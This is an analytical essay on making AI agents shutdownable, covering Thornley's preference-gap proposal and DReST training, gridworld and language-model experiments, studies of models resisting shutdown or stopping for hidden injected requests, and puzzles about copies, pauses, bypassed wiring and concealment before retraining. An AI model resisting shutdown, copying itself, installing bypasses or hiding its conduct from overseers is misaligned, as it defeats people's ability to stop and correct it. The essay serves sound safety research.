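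If the gaps closed completely, the effect on shutdown would depend on how the agent came to rank long lives against short ones. In the earlier paperclip example, it would resist shutdown if paperclips counted equally in both, and allow it if those in a long life counted a tenth as much. In other situations it might accept a loss to get its button pressed. Its safety would then depend on a weighting that its trainers hadn't chosen.

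## What training and shutdown experiments show about preferences

Thornley describes how an agent with preference gaps would behave, but trainers first have to produce one. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. Other researchers have tested how language models without this training respond to attempts to shut them down. These experiments all record what models do, and it is often unclear which preference, if any, explains it.

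### How DReST rewards random choice

Under DReST, an agent does the same small task many times, and each time it can choose an early or a late shutdown. The more often it has already chosen one of these, the less reward trainers give it for choosing that one again. They also make sure the agent can't observe or remember its earlier runs.

Suppose the agent does the task twice, choosing a short or long life each time. It earns 1 for doing the task perfectly at either length, but loses 10% of the second reward if it chooses the same length again. If it always chooses the long life, it earns 1 and then 0.9, or 1.9 in total. If it chooses each length half the time, it has a 50% chance of a repeat, so it earns 0.95 on average in the second run and 1.95 in total. If it chooses the long life 70% of the time, the chance of a repeat is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and it earns 1.942 on average. An even split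 is the best it can do without remembering its first choice. If it could remember, it could earn 2 by always switching, but it would then be following a fixed plan instead of choosing at random.

The full formula covers any number of runs. In run number i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 (0.9 in the example), N is how many earlier runs had the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The term (i − 1)/k raises the reward in later runs by the same proportion whichever length the agent picks, which offsets the general decline in reward as repeats accumulate. With this term, always choosing one length earns about 1.949 and choosing evenly earns about 2.001, so an even split still earns more.

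Whoever trains the agent therefore has to supply a score for the task, count the available lengths and estimate m, but doesn't have to know what the agent wants. This is an advantage over utility indifference, where the correction has to match the agent's own utility function.

Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected DReST reward over two or more runs is as neutral and as useful as possible, on measures they define. The theorem predicts how an agent will behave if training succeeds completely, but not what it will want or, as the CoinRun experiments showed, how it will behave outside training.

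### Coins and a button

The neutrality score measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices between lengths. If it picks one of two lengths with probability p, the score is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always picks the same length. An agent that picks the long life 999 times in a thousand scores about 0.01, although it counts as having no preference under the strict behavioural definition. The usefulness score is the value of the coins the agent collects, as a share of the most it could have collected in a life of the length it chose.

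Thornley and colleagues tested DReST on very simple agents in gridworlds, which are small mazes made of square cells. In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent enters a cell with a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with a default reward equal to the coin's value.

| Reward | Neutrality score | Usefulness score |
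|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The default agents almost always pressed the button and took the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, and usually took the best coin for the length they had chosen. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the default agents, because they learned about both coins and lengths from each run.

These agents still collected less overall. An agent that divides its runs evenly between coins worth 2 and 3 averages 2.5 but still gets a perfect usefulness score. So the similar scores don't resolve Thorstad's complaint that an agent often does more good in a longer life.

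In more complicated settings, trainers may have only a rough idea of m. To test how much this matters, Thornley and colleagues left m out and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 when the varied coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. An agent can score 0.5 while choosing one length about 89% of the time, which is hardly neutral in the ordinary sense. They argue that this would still be enough, much as in the ice cream shop, because someone who decides by flipping a biased coin has no reason to pay to bias it further.

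The agents in these experiments stored separate numbers for each situation, so they could not apply what they had learned to a new situation.

### New gridworlds and written choices

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, repeated the experiment with neural networks. They trained the networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others, none of which was a copy, rotation or reflection of a training gridworld. They used two training algorithms, PPO and A2C. Both are policy-search methods, which Orseau and Armstrong's results on safe interruptibility didn't cover. Thornley and colleagues describe a 2017 test by Leike and colleagues in which an agent trained with A2C learned to resist shutdown, while one trained with Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed it.

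| Training | Neutrality score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

In unfamiliar gridworlds the DReST networks still varied the length of their runs, though not very evenly. An agent that chose one length 79% of the time would score about 0.75. More surprisingly, the DReST networks were more useful than the default networks, which had done better on the training gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random may have stopped the DReST networks from fitting their training set too closely.

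They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, on written versions of the same choice. On 1,000 new prompts, it picked the best short option 564 times, the best long option 436 times, and never anything else. In a further test, the model could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer, but doing so lowered its reward for a life of any given length. Models trained with the default reward influenced the overseer on 91% of 100 prompts, and DReST models on 47%. This is a large fall, but a model that had only learned to pick between two options at random would do so about as often as the DReST models.

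A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a better test, using Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained both models on 2,048 prompts that described a task, such as writing a policy memo, and offered a better and a worse result in a shorter or a longer life. In these prompts, each choice had a guaranteed outcome. The researchers then gave the models 500 prompts with tasks such as drafting a speech for a mayor. These prompts involved lotteries, in which the model could give something up to make a longer life more likely.

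| | Score if shut down after 60,000 steps | Score if shut down after 110,000 steps | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 4 (probability 0.6) | 9 (probability 0.4) | 6.0 |
| Pay to change the odds | 3 (probability 0.3) | 8 (probability 0.7) | 6.5 |

A model that maximises its expected score gives something up to change the odds, while a neutral model does not. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to each answer.

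| Model | Neutrality score on choices with certain outcomes | Average probability of paying | Prompts where paying is the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 0.009 | 0.620 | 59.4% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 0.998 | 0.297 | 0.6% |
| Llama, before DReST | 0.709 | 0.418 | 53.0% |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.999 | 0.227 | 0.0% |

The probability of paying fell well below 0.5. If DReST had only made the models more random, it would have moved towards 0.5, so training on choices with certain outcomes seems to have changed how the models treat lotteries. This is the best evidence so far for the step from POST to Neutrality.

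A neutral agent never gives up score to change the odds of running for longer or shorter. The trained Qwen would do so on fewer than 1% of the prompts if a program always used its most likely answer, and on about 30% if the program sampled answers according to their probabilities. Some of this may be confusion rather than a preference for running longer. In a set of control prompts, the trained Qwen only weakly preferred to leave the odds alone, even though changing them lowered both the expected score and the score at each length.

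Other controls show that the two models learned different things. When changing the odds raised the score at every length, Qwen tended to change them, as a neutral agent would. Llama was reluctant to change them even then, as if it had learned to leave the timing of shutdown alone. The main test could not have revealed this difference, because a model that refuses only shifts that lower its score would give the same answers there as a model that refuses all shifts. Llama's rule might be safer than Neutrality, but the training wasn't intended to teach it.

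Llama's results before training also weaken the argument about the biased coin. It already chose fairly randomly between lengths, with a neutrality score well above the 0.5 that Thornley and colleagues treat as fairly neutral, yet on more than half of the lottery prompts its most likely answer was to pay. These results show that a model can choose at random between short and long lives and still pay to change its odds, though a more capable model might not do both.

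### Is neutrality simple enough to generalise?

POST is meant to protect people from an agent that has learned the wrong goals, so it would be a poor safeguard if it were as hard to teach as the right goals. Thornley and colleagues expect it to be easier, because neutrality and the discount that rewards it are simple. Good goals are complex, and they think this complexity is a major reason why trainers struggle to reward the right behaviour and why agents can learn the wrong goals even from accurate rewards.

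The claim about accurate rewards is fairly convincing. Once trainers have decided when a run ends, a clock can measure its length. Judging a policy memo takes skill, and a model may learn to please the judge instead of writing a good memo. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* suggests that AI companies could use their existing training tasks and add clear ways for the agent to change how long it runs, such as asking for more time. But DReST also depends on the task score. If the scoring accidentally favoured getting round restrictions, DReST would reward this at every run length, and a neutral agent that had come to value it might still resist shutdown.

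Simplicity is weaker protection against learning the wrong rule. It helps only if the intended rule is simpler than its rivals, and in CoinRun "run right" was at least as simple as "fetch the coin". Simple rival rules also fit the written prompts. A model could earn the full reward by choosing at random between lives of different lengths, or by choosing at random between the best options in any two groups, whatever distinguishes the groups. The second rule would lead it to choose at random in many situations that have nothing to do with shutdown. Neutrality, rather than POST, protects people, so the model also has to extend what it learned from guaranteed outcomes to lotteries, which Qwen and Llama did only in part.

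A test on cases kept out of training can show that a model hasn't simply memorised its answers. It can also help estimate how often the model will fail on cases of the same kind. For example, if a model passes 500 independent cases without failing any, its true failure rate is probably below about 0.6%. This estimate doesn't extend to cases of a different kind, and the test can't distinguish between rules that give the same answers on every test case. The lottery prompts and their controls were more informative because the researchers built them so that likely rules would give different answers. But the models only chose between written descriptions, and no answer affected how long they actually ran.

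Cullen and colleagues plan to compare how well POST and other training targets carry over to new situations. That would test the claim about simplicity directly.

### Do language models have stable preferences?

DReST training assumes much less about a model than asking what it really wants does, but Neutrality still refers to the agent's preferences at each trajectory length. If a model ranked two speeches differently every time the question was reworded, it would be hard to say whether allowing shutdown was better for it at each length.

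*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) presents evidence that language models have fairly coherent preferences. Models chose between many pairs of described outcomes, and a utility function fitted the answers of larger models better. This supports the claim that models have a utility function in the descriptive sense, at least for questions of that form. It also suggests a difficulty for Thornley, because if larger models tend towards complete preferences, DReST has to create gaps in their preferences that ordinary training removes. Before DReST training, Qwen chose the longer life with an average probability of 0.995.

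A utility function also implies trade-offs, which researchers can look for directly. In a game described in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), a model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but choosing 3 also brings a period of shutdown. The researchers rank the length of the period from 0 (no shutdown) to 10 (the longest imaginable). A model that prefers to avoid shutdown should choose 3 when the rank is low and switch to 2 at some higher rank. The rank at which it switches would show how much shutdown it accepts for one more point. Another version of the game replaces shutdown with human oversight.

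However, the prompt also gives the model the goal of maximising points. A model that always chose 3 might not mind shutdown, or it might mind but follow the instruction anyway. A model that switched might dislike shutdown, or it might have guessed that the researchers mentioned shutdown because they expected it to matter. Varying the prompt could help to separate these explanations, but only if the model's choices don't depend too heavily on wording, and shutdown experiments suggest that they often do.

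### Resistance under different wordings

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known of these experiments. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

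According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's instructions included a request to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the researchers made clear that it should allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when they told it that this instruction took priority over any other.

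Thorstad thinks these results provide little evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. The task involved no significant harm, and after the researchers changed the instructions, resistance persisted mostly in one of the thirteen models. These are good reasons not to generalise too far, but the first set of rates is still striking because the models had been told they were about to be shut down and mostly carried on.

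Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which researchers changed the instructions step by step and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Instructions | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but allow any shutdown that comes | 84% |
| Put allowing shutdown above everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
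| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Solve the problems, with shutdown only after they are finished | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, so a model that looked around before complying also failed. Gemini complied immediately in 7% of runs, but it may not have fought shutdown in all of the other 93%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

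Perfect compliance in 1,000 runs is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and Google DeepMind's researchers don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than Google DeepMind's, even when Google DeepMind's researchers tried both in their own version of the test.

### One behaviour with several explanations

Google DeepMind's team conclude that conflicting instructions explain resistance to shutdown better than a wish to survive does. When Gemini was asked to allow shutdown but didn't, its written reasoning always mentioned the need to finish its task or avoid losing its work. A commenter objects that theorists predicted exactly this, since a model that avoids shutdown to finish a task treats staying on as a means. The commenter adds that clear instructions may work only because the model currently cares more about following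 them. One of the researchers replies that the model's reasoning was about a single task and doesn't show a general tendency to preserve itself.

The experiment can't settle this disagreement, because once the instructions are clear, a model with a mild wish to survive and a strong tendency to obey will comply every time, and so will a model with no wish to survive. Compliance despite the threat to wipe and replace the model shows at most that any such wish was too weak to outweigh a clear instruction.

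The disagreement probably matters less for Thornley's proposal than it seems. If a model resists shutdown because it values running for longer, whether for its own sake or to finish a task, it prefers some longer trajectories to shorter ones. A neutral model has no such preference, so it wouldn't give anything up to avoid shutdown for either reason.

A more troublesome explanation is that Gemini may have believed it was supposed to get round the shutdown. In 33% of the runs where it didn't comply with the original instructions, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When the researchers had asked it in advance to allow shutdown, there were fewer failures, but the share rose to 89%. A model with this belief may count getting round the shutdown as success, however long it runs afterwards, and would then resist even if it were neutral.

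### Requests that a model can check

It may also be unclear to a model whether a request to stop comes from someone entitled to make it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven more recent models and let them check a digital signature to see whether the request came from a trusted operator. They inserted the request partway through records of programming work and looked at what the model did next. The records came from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations with real developers. They used six wordings of the request and ten positions in each record, and collected 63,000 responses.

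The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran the coding benchmarks with no signature and no trusted operator. In a separate test without signatures, they hid requests to stop in files and query results that the model read while working. The model was supposed to ignore these requests.

| Model, on Terminal-Bench | Didn't comply, with a way to check | Didn't comply, with no way to check | Stopped for a hidden request |
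|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 always complied with shutdown requests it could check, but failed to comply almost a quarter of the time when it couldn't check them. We would expect this from a model that stops for its operators and distrusts other requests. But doubt about the source can't explain every failure, because 60.8% of the failures on SWE-chat came after a model had verified the signature. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it.

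The models' stated reasons, which another model sorted into categories, give some idea of what else was involved. The most common reason was suspicion of the request on Terminal-Bench (38.6% of failures) and putting the task first on SWE-chat (25.8%). On SWE-bench, models gave no reason in just over half of the failures. Biyani and colleagues don't treat the stated reasons as the models' real motives, which seems right, especially when so many models simply kept working.

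The wording of the request mattered here too. Without the signature check, models failed most often when they were warned that they had used 95% of their token budget, the amount of text they could process, and then ordered to stop. Failure rates were 20.6% on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench. They failed least often when a human overseer requested a halt, at 0.9% and 3.1%. Kimi responded to one budget warning by writing that it had to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. The position of the request had opposite effects on different models. With the check available, Qwen's failure rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% when the request came early in the record to 2.9% when it came near the end, while DeepSeek's on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% to 6.1%.

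A theorist could still fit a utility function to these choices by treating each wording and position as part of the outcome. But a function that assigned separate values to stopping after a budget warning and stopping after an overseer's request would be little help in predicting how the model would respond to a new request. Developers might do better to measure how often the model stops across many kinds of request, as these tests do.

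Stopping on request is also different from being neutral. These tests require the model to end its own work, whereas Thornley's shutdown argument concerns whether an agent interferes when people try to shut it down. A POST-agent that could either stop immediately or continue for a known time would choose at random, so trainers would have to teach it separately to stop when asked.

A model that stops readily is not always safer. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request, but it stopped for most of the hidden ones. Qwen ignored more genuine requests than any other model on Terminal-Bench and never stopped for a hidden one. Part of this difference may come from how readily each model accepts text that claims authority, rather than from a preference about how long to run.

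## What counts as shutdown

All three proposals allow much less uncertainty about what counts as shutdown than about the agent's other goals. People can leave a neutral agent running without knowing whether it wants paperclips or staples, but they need to know which event it treats as shutdown. An agent with utility indifference applies its correction only in worlds where a certain event happens, and a shutdown-seeking agent wants a certain state to come about, so these designs also need a definite line between being shut down and not.

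Carey and Everitt distinguish a human's shutdown request, the agent's decision to obey it, and the shutdown itself. An agent can decide to obey and still not shut down if it has already built helpers that ignore requests. It can also shut down without deciding anything if somebody cuts its power. The proposals define shutdown at different points in this sequence.

| Proposal | What counts as shutdown | How the agent regards it | A case that falls outside |
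|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | A physical event X that sets off explosives | It is indifferent to whether X happens | Somebody lights the fuse by hand |
| Goldstein and Robinson | Computing use below a threshold, or ceasing to exist | It wants this above all | A different program carries on the agent's work |
| Thornley | Receiving a specific signal | It doesn't care when this happens | The agent keeps running after the signal |

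Armstrong would like X to be a quantum measurement because an AI might work out in advance how an ordinary coin will land. If it became certain that X would come out as 1, the correction would require the average utility of worlds it considered impossible, which means dividing zero by zero. The AI is indifferent to the measurement but not to being blown up. If a fire threatened to set off the explosives, or an overseer gave up on X and lit the fuse, the correction wouldn't apply, and the AI would have its usual reasons to put out the fire or stop the overseer.

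Goldstein and Robinson define shutdown both as a limit on computing power and as ceasing to exist, and the advantages they claim for shutdown as a goal depend on different definitions. A limit on computing power is easy to specify, but an agent with a faulty meter could be wrong about having reached it. It is hard to be wrong about shutdown only if it means ceasing to exist. The exact threshold also matters for the slow shutdown they suggest as a deterrent. Suppose developers define shutdown as less than 1% of normal use and set the slow shutdown at 2%. If the agent learned in training that anything under 5% counts as shutdown, the slow shutdown would satisfy its goal and so would not deter it.

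Thorstad replaces the button with a shutdown request, which people could make in any form. He also requires the agent to comply only in certain circumstances, chiefly when its actions would lead to a catastrophe. This is probably closer to how people would stop a capable assistant, but a request in ordinary words is harder to tell from a joke or a forgery than a signal on a dedicated channel.

### Two ways to measure a life

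Thornley has a good reason to define shutdown by a signal, so that getting hit by a car doesn't count. A neutral agent won't give anything up to change when it shuts down, so if getting hit did count, a neutral robot might not bother to avoid cars. In Thornley's example, a rubbish-collecting robot knows that the signal will come at timestep 5. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has an even chance of either earning 1 at each of the first four timesteps or being wrecked and earning nothing. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it earns nothing at the first timestep and 1 at each of the next three. Since the signal comes at the same time in every case, all these lives have the same length. Crossing is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 3, so the robot waits.

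The length of a life could be measured up to when the agent receives the signal (Rule A) or up to when the agent's process stops running (Rule B). If the signal always stops the process immediately in training, and nothing else ever does, the two rules agree about every life the agent has experienced.

Rule B gives a bad result at the roadside. Suppose there is also a tiny chance that a car will mount the pavement at once and hit the robot while it waits. Under Rule B, a robot that gets hit has a short life and earns nothing, whether it crossed or waited. If it survives, it has a long life and earns 4 for crossing or 3 for waiting. Crossing is just as good in a short life and better in a long one, so a neutral robot always crosses, even though crossing destroys it half the time.

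Rule A gives a bad result when the agent can ignore the signal. Suppose the signal comes at step 2, and the agent can comply, for a total of 1, or continue, for a total of 11. Under Rule A both lives have the same length, so the agent prefers to continue. Under Rule B they have different lengths, so it has no preference and might do either. If continuing takes a little off the total (1 in the table) and neither choice is certain to work, Neutrality determines the agent's choice under Rule B.

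| | Total if the process stops at step 2 | Total if it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 1 (probability 0.99) | 11 (probability 0.01) |
| Continue | 0 (probability 0.01) | 10 (probability 0.99) |

Under Rule B, a neutral agent compares 1 for complying with 0 for continuing, and 11 with 10, so it complies. Under Rule A, there is only one length, so the agent compares the averages, 1.1 for complying and 9.9 for continuing, and continues. It would do so even if continuing lowered each value by 9 instead of 1.

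This choice doesn't arise in Thornley's formal model. He represents a paperclip-maker's life as a list of the paperclips it makes at each timestep, ending in "shutdown", so nothing can come after shutdown. In an earlier statement of the proposal, he describes a button that sends a signal that makes the agent shut down immediately. If the agent always shuts down immediately, the two rules give the same result. An agent that valued only what it achieved before the signal would also have nothing to gain by continuing after it. But if nothing ever happened after a signal in training, we can't tell from training whether the agent values what comes afterwards.

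A combined rule handles both cases. Under it, a life ends once both the signal has arrived and the process has stopped. A wrecked robot's life then lasts until the signal at timestep 5, as it would have if the robot had waited, so the robot has a reason to avoid the car. An agent that ignores the signal lengthens its life, so a neutral agent won't give anything up to ignore it. But the combined rule agrees with Rules A and B whenever the signal immediately stops a running process. To teach it, trainers would therefore need runs in which the signal failed and runs in which something else stopped the agent.

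### Which choices are the same, and which are mistakes

Because Thornley defines preference by what an agent would choose, a critic can raise Kripke's objections that dispositions are finite and include mistakes.

Thornley counts never receiving the shutdown signal as one more trajectory length, and no trainer can take an agent through a whole life of that length. Trainers can also try finite lengths only up to some limit. Suppose an agent chooses at random between lives of every length they try, up to a thousand steps. It might do the same with all longer lives, or it might treat every life of over a million steps as equally long. It might then prefer ten million steps to two million, because it could make more paperclips, and give something up to get the extra time. Testers could describe such lives to the agent and offer it the choice, so its dispositions may well determine how it treats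 them, even though its training doesn't. Its dispositions wouldn't cover a life too long for it ever to consider, but such a life would also hardly affect what it does.

Deciding which options are the same is harder in practice. To find out whether an agent chooses at random, testers have to offer it the same choice repeatedly, and no two occasions are exactly alike. An agent that picked the long life on even dates and the short life on odd ones would look random to a tester who ignored the date. But on even dates it would reliably choose to keep running, and might give something up to do so. DReST training makes such a scheme hard to follow because the agent can't tell its runs apart, but a deployed agent can usually find out the date.

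Testers also have to decide which lives have the same length. Suppose an agent always continues after receiving the signal. Under Rule B, this counts as a preference between lives of different lengths, so the agent fails POST. Under Rule A, it counts as a preference between lives of the same length, which POST permits. Two testers who observe the same behavior can therefore disagree about whether the agent has passed.

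Mistakes are less of a problem for Thornley than they were for the dispositional account of meaning. He defines what an agent prefers as what it reliably chooses, so it can't choose against its preferences by mistake.

The agent's beliefs raise the same difficulty. Neutrality depends on what an agent expects at each possible length of its life, and an agent that mistakes a real shutdown signal for static will expect its life to go on. Its behaviour so far may fit both a neutral agent with a false belief and an agent that isn't neutral. The first description suggests making the signal clearer, the second suggests more training in neutrality, and engineers can try each to see what works. If both repairs worked, they would have a safe agent without learning which description had been right.

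### Copies, pauses and successors

The examples so far have had only one process to stop. Suppose that an agent expects the signal at step 2 and can first copy itself to another server. It will make 1 paperclip without the copy, or 11 counting the copy's output. Either way, the signal arrives at step 2 and stops the original process, so the two options have the same length under Rule A, Rule B and the combined rule. If the agent cares about the total, it will make the copy, and would give up as many as nine paperclips to do so.

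Thornley expects exact copies of a neutral agent to be neutral too. Such a copy wouldn't give up anything to avoid its own shutdown signal, but people can't send that signal until they know the copy exists. Carey and Everitt count a system as shut down only when any agents it has created have shut down as well. If an agent's life were measured until its last copy stopped, making a copy would lengthen that life, and a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to do so. Somebody would still have to decide which creations count. An exact copy clearly does, but it is less clear whether a simple script the agent left running does, or a company it founded.

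The broad definition that improves Thornley's design could make a shutdown-seeking agent much worse. A neutral agent doesn't care when shutdown happens, so a broad definition gives it less to interfere with, but an agent that wants shutdown has more to destroy. Goldstein and Robinson report a reviewer's example of an agent that considers itself identical with all its copies and similar versions. It might try to destroy the whole world to make sure all of itself was permanently shut down. Other views of identity could make the goal too easy. An agent that thinks it dies when it splits in two could get what it wants by copying itself. One that thinks it ceases to exist whenever it changes would have no reason to do any work.

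When an agent is paused, it is unclear whether a restart resumes its life. Suppose that operators send the shutdown signal on Friday and may restart the agent on Monday. If its life ended on Friday, a restart doesn't affect the length of that life. An agent that valued Monday's work would then have a reason to give something up for a restart, perhaps by leaving a job half finished in a way that only it could complete. If the weekend is a gap in one long life, the restart lengthens that life, and a neutral agent won't give anything up for it. Similarly, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt address this by requiring that people can always shut an agent down without doing harm.

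Retraining is more worrying, because Thornley relies on people shutting down a reckless agent and changing its preferences. Suppose a paperclip-making agent is sure to receive the signal at step 5, and people will then retrain it to make staples if they have noticed anything wrong. If it cares how many paperclips the network makes after that, it has a reason to hide what it is doing. Hiding doesn't change when the signal comes, so Neutrality doesn't discourage it. Thornley deliberately aims only for shutdown, whereas corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues define it, also requires an agent to let people modify it.

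Armstrong also considers an AI that rewrites its own utility function, and treats his correction as a filter that the new function should pass through. Applying the filter twice has the same effect as applying it once, so people could test a new function by applying the filter and seeing whether anything changed. He expects the AI to keep the filter unless it has a special reason not to, such as another agent threatening to blow up any AI that has one. But the filter affects only worlds in which X happens, so an AI could pass the test and still defeat the filter's purpose by raising the value of defecting in all the other worlds.

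### What engineers can settle

Engineers could make the signal cut the agent's power. The agent would then need no concept of shutdown, because the wiring would determine what happened when the signal came. It would no longer face the choice between complying and continuing, where Rule A gave the wrong answer. But if the agent has learned Rule A, the same problem arises earlier, when it can still tamper with the wiring. Suppose it can install a bypass, so that the signal arrives at step 2 as before and does nothing. The totals are again 1 and 11. Under Rule A, the bypass leaves the length unchanged, so the agent would give up as much as 9 to install it. Under Rule B or the combined rule, the bypass makes a longer life more likely, and a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything for that.

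Armstrong's proposal also requires the wiring to match the utility function. Engineers can choose which event sets off the explosives, but the AI must apply its correction in exactly the worlds where that event happens. Engineers can ensure this if they write both the utility function and the AI's model of the world, but probably not if both emerged in training.

Trainers could accept Rule A and teach the agent to prefer complying to continuing, since POST allows any preference between lives of the same length. This would be what Thornley calls Reliable Aversion, a dependable dislike of resisting shutdown. He recommends trying to instil it, but he designed POST as a backup in case that fails. It might fail partly because what counts as resisting depends on what people want. For example, avoiding an early shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resisting, but avoiding it by satisfying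 the user doesn't.

Measuring length requires no such judgement, and a fixed signal on one channel can be interpreted in fewer ways than a rich goal can. Engineers could list most of these interpretations: the moment when somebody presses the button, when the signal arrives, when the program recognises it, and when the process stops. They could then build training runs that separate these moments, much as a few levels with randomly placed coins taught the CoinRun agent to fetch the coin. That should greatly reduce doubt about the signal, but it would help less with copies and successors, where the doubt is about what counts as the agent.

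The independent shutdown mechanisms that Thornley recommends would also help protect people from a misreading if the agent's chances of misreading each one were independent. With three mechanisms and a 1% chance of misreading each, the agent would then misread all three only once in a million times. But the chances may not be independent if the agent learned about all three in the same training.

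The definition that keeps the robot away from cars also allows a worse outcome. Suppose an agent has learned to measure the length of its life up to a radio signal, and its operators keep a power switch in reserve. If they cut the power before sending the signal, the agent will stop working, but by its own measure its life won't have ended. It will therefore treat the power cut as the robot treats a passing car, and may use resources to prevent it. A backup switch helps only if the agent treats it as another form of shutdown, so trainers have to include each mechanism when they teach the agent to be neutral.

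A more general reply is that safety requires only the right behaviour, whatever concept of shutdown the agent has, if any. Carey and Everitt define obedience in this way. Let H = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown and S = 0 that the agent and any agents it has created have shut down. The agent is obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

where "do" means that somebody sets the request directly, whether or not it would have come about otherwise. This matters because an agent might arrange things so that nobody ever asked it to stop. It would then never disobey an actual request, which is enough for a weaker condition that Carey and Everitt call obedience "on distribution". To meet the full condition, it would also have to shut down if somebody did ask.

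On this definition, people decide what S covers. They can stipulate that a paused agent has shut down, or that one with a surviving copy hasn't, so it no longer matters whether any fact settles what the agent means by "shutdown". That removes indeterminacy from the standard, but not from every argument that an agent will meet it. Goldstein and Robinson expect an agent that escapes its sandbox to switch itself off because that is what it wants, so their prediction depends on whether they are right about what it wants. Thornley predicts that an agent will leave its switch alone because it is neutral about length, which requires it to have learned a suitable measure of length. If several measures fit its training, people can find out how it behaves only by testing cases in which the measures differ. Some of those tests, such as letting it copy itself to a server they don't control, would be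 dangerous.
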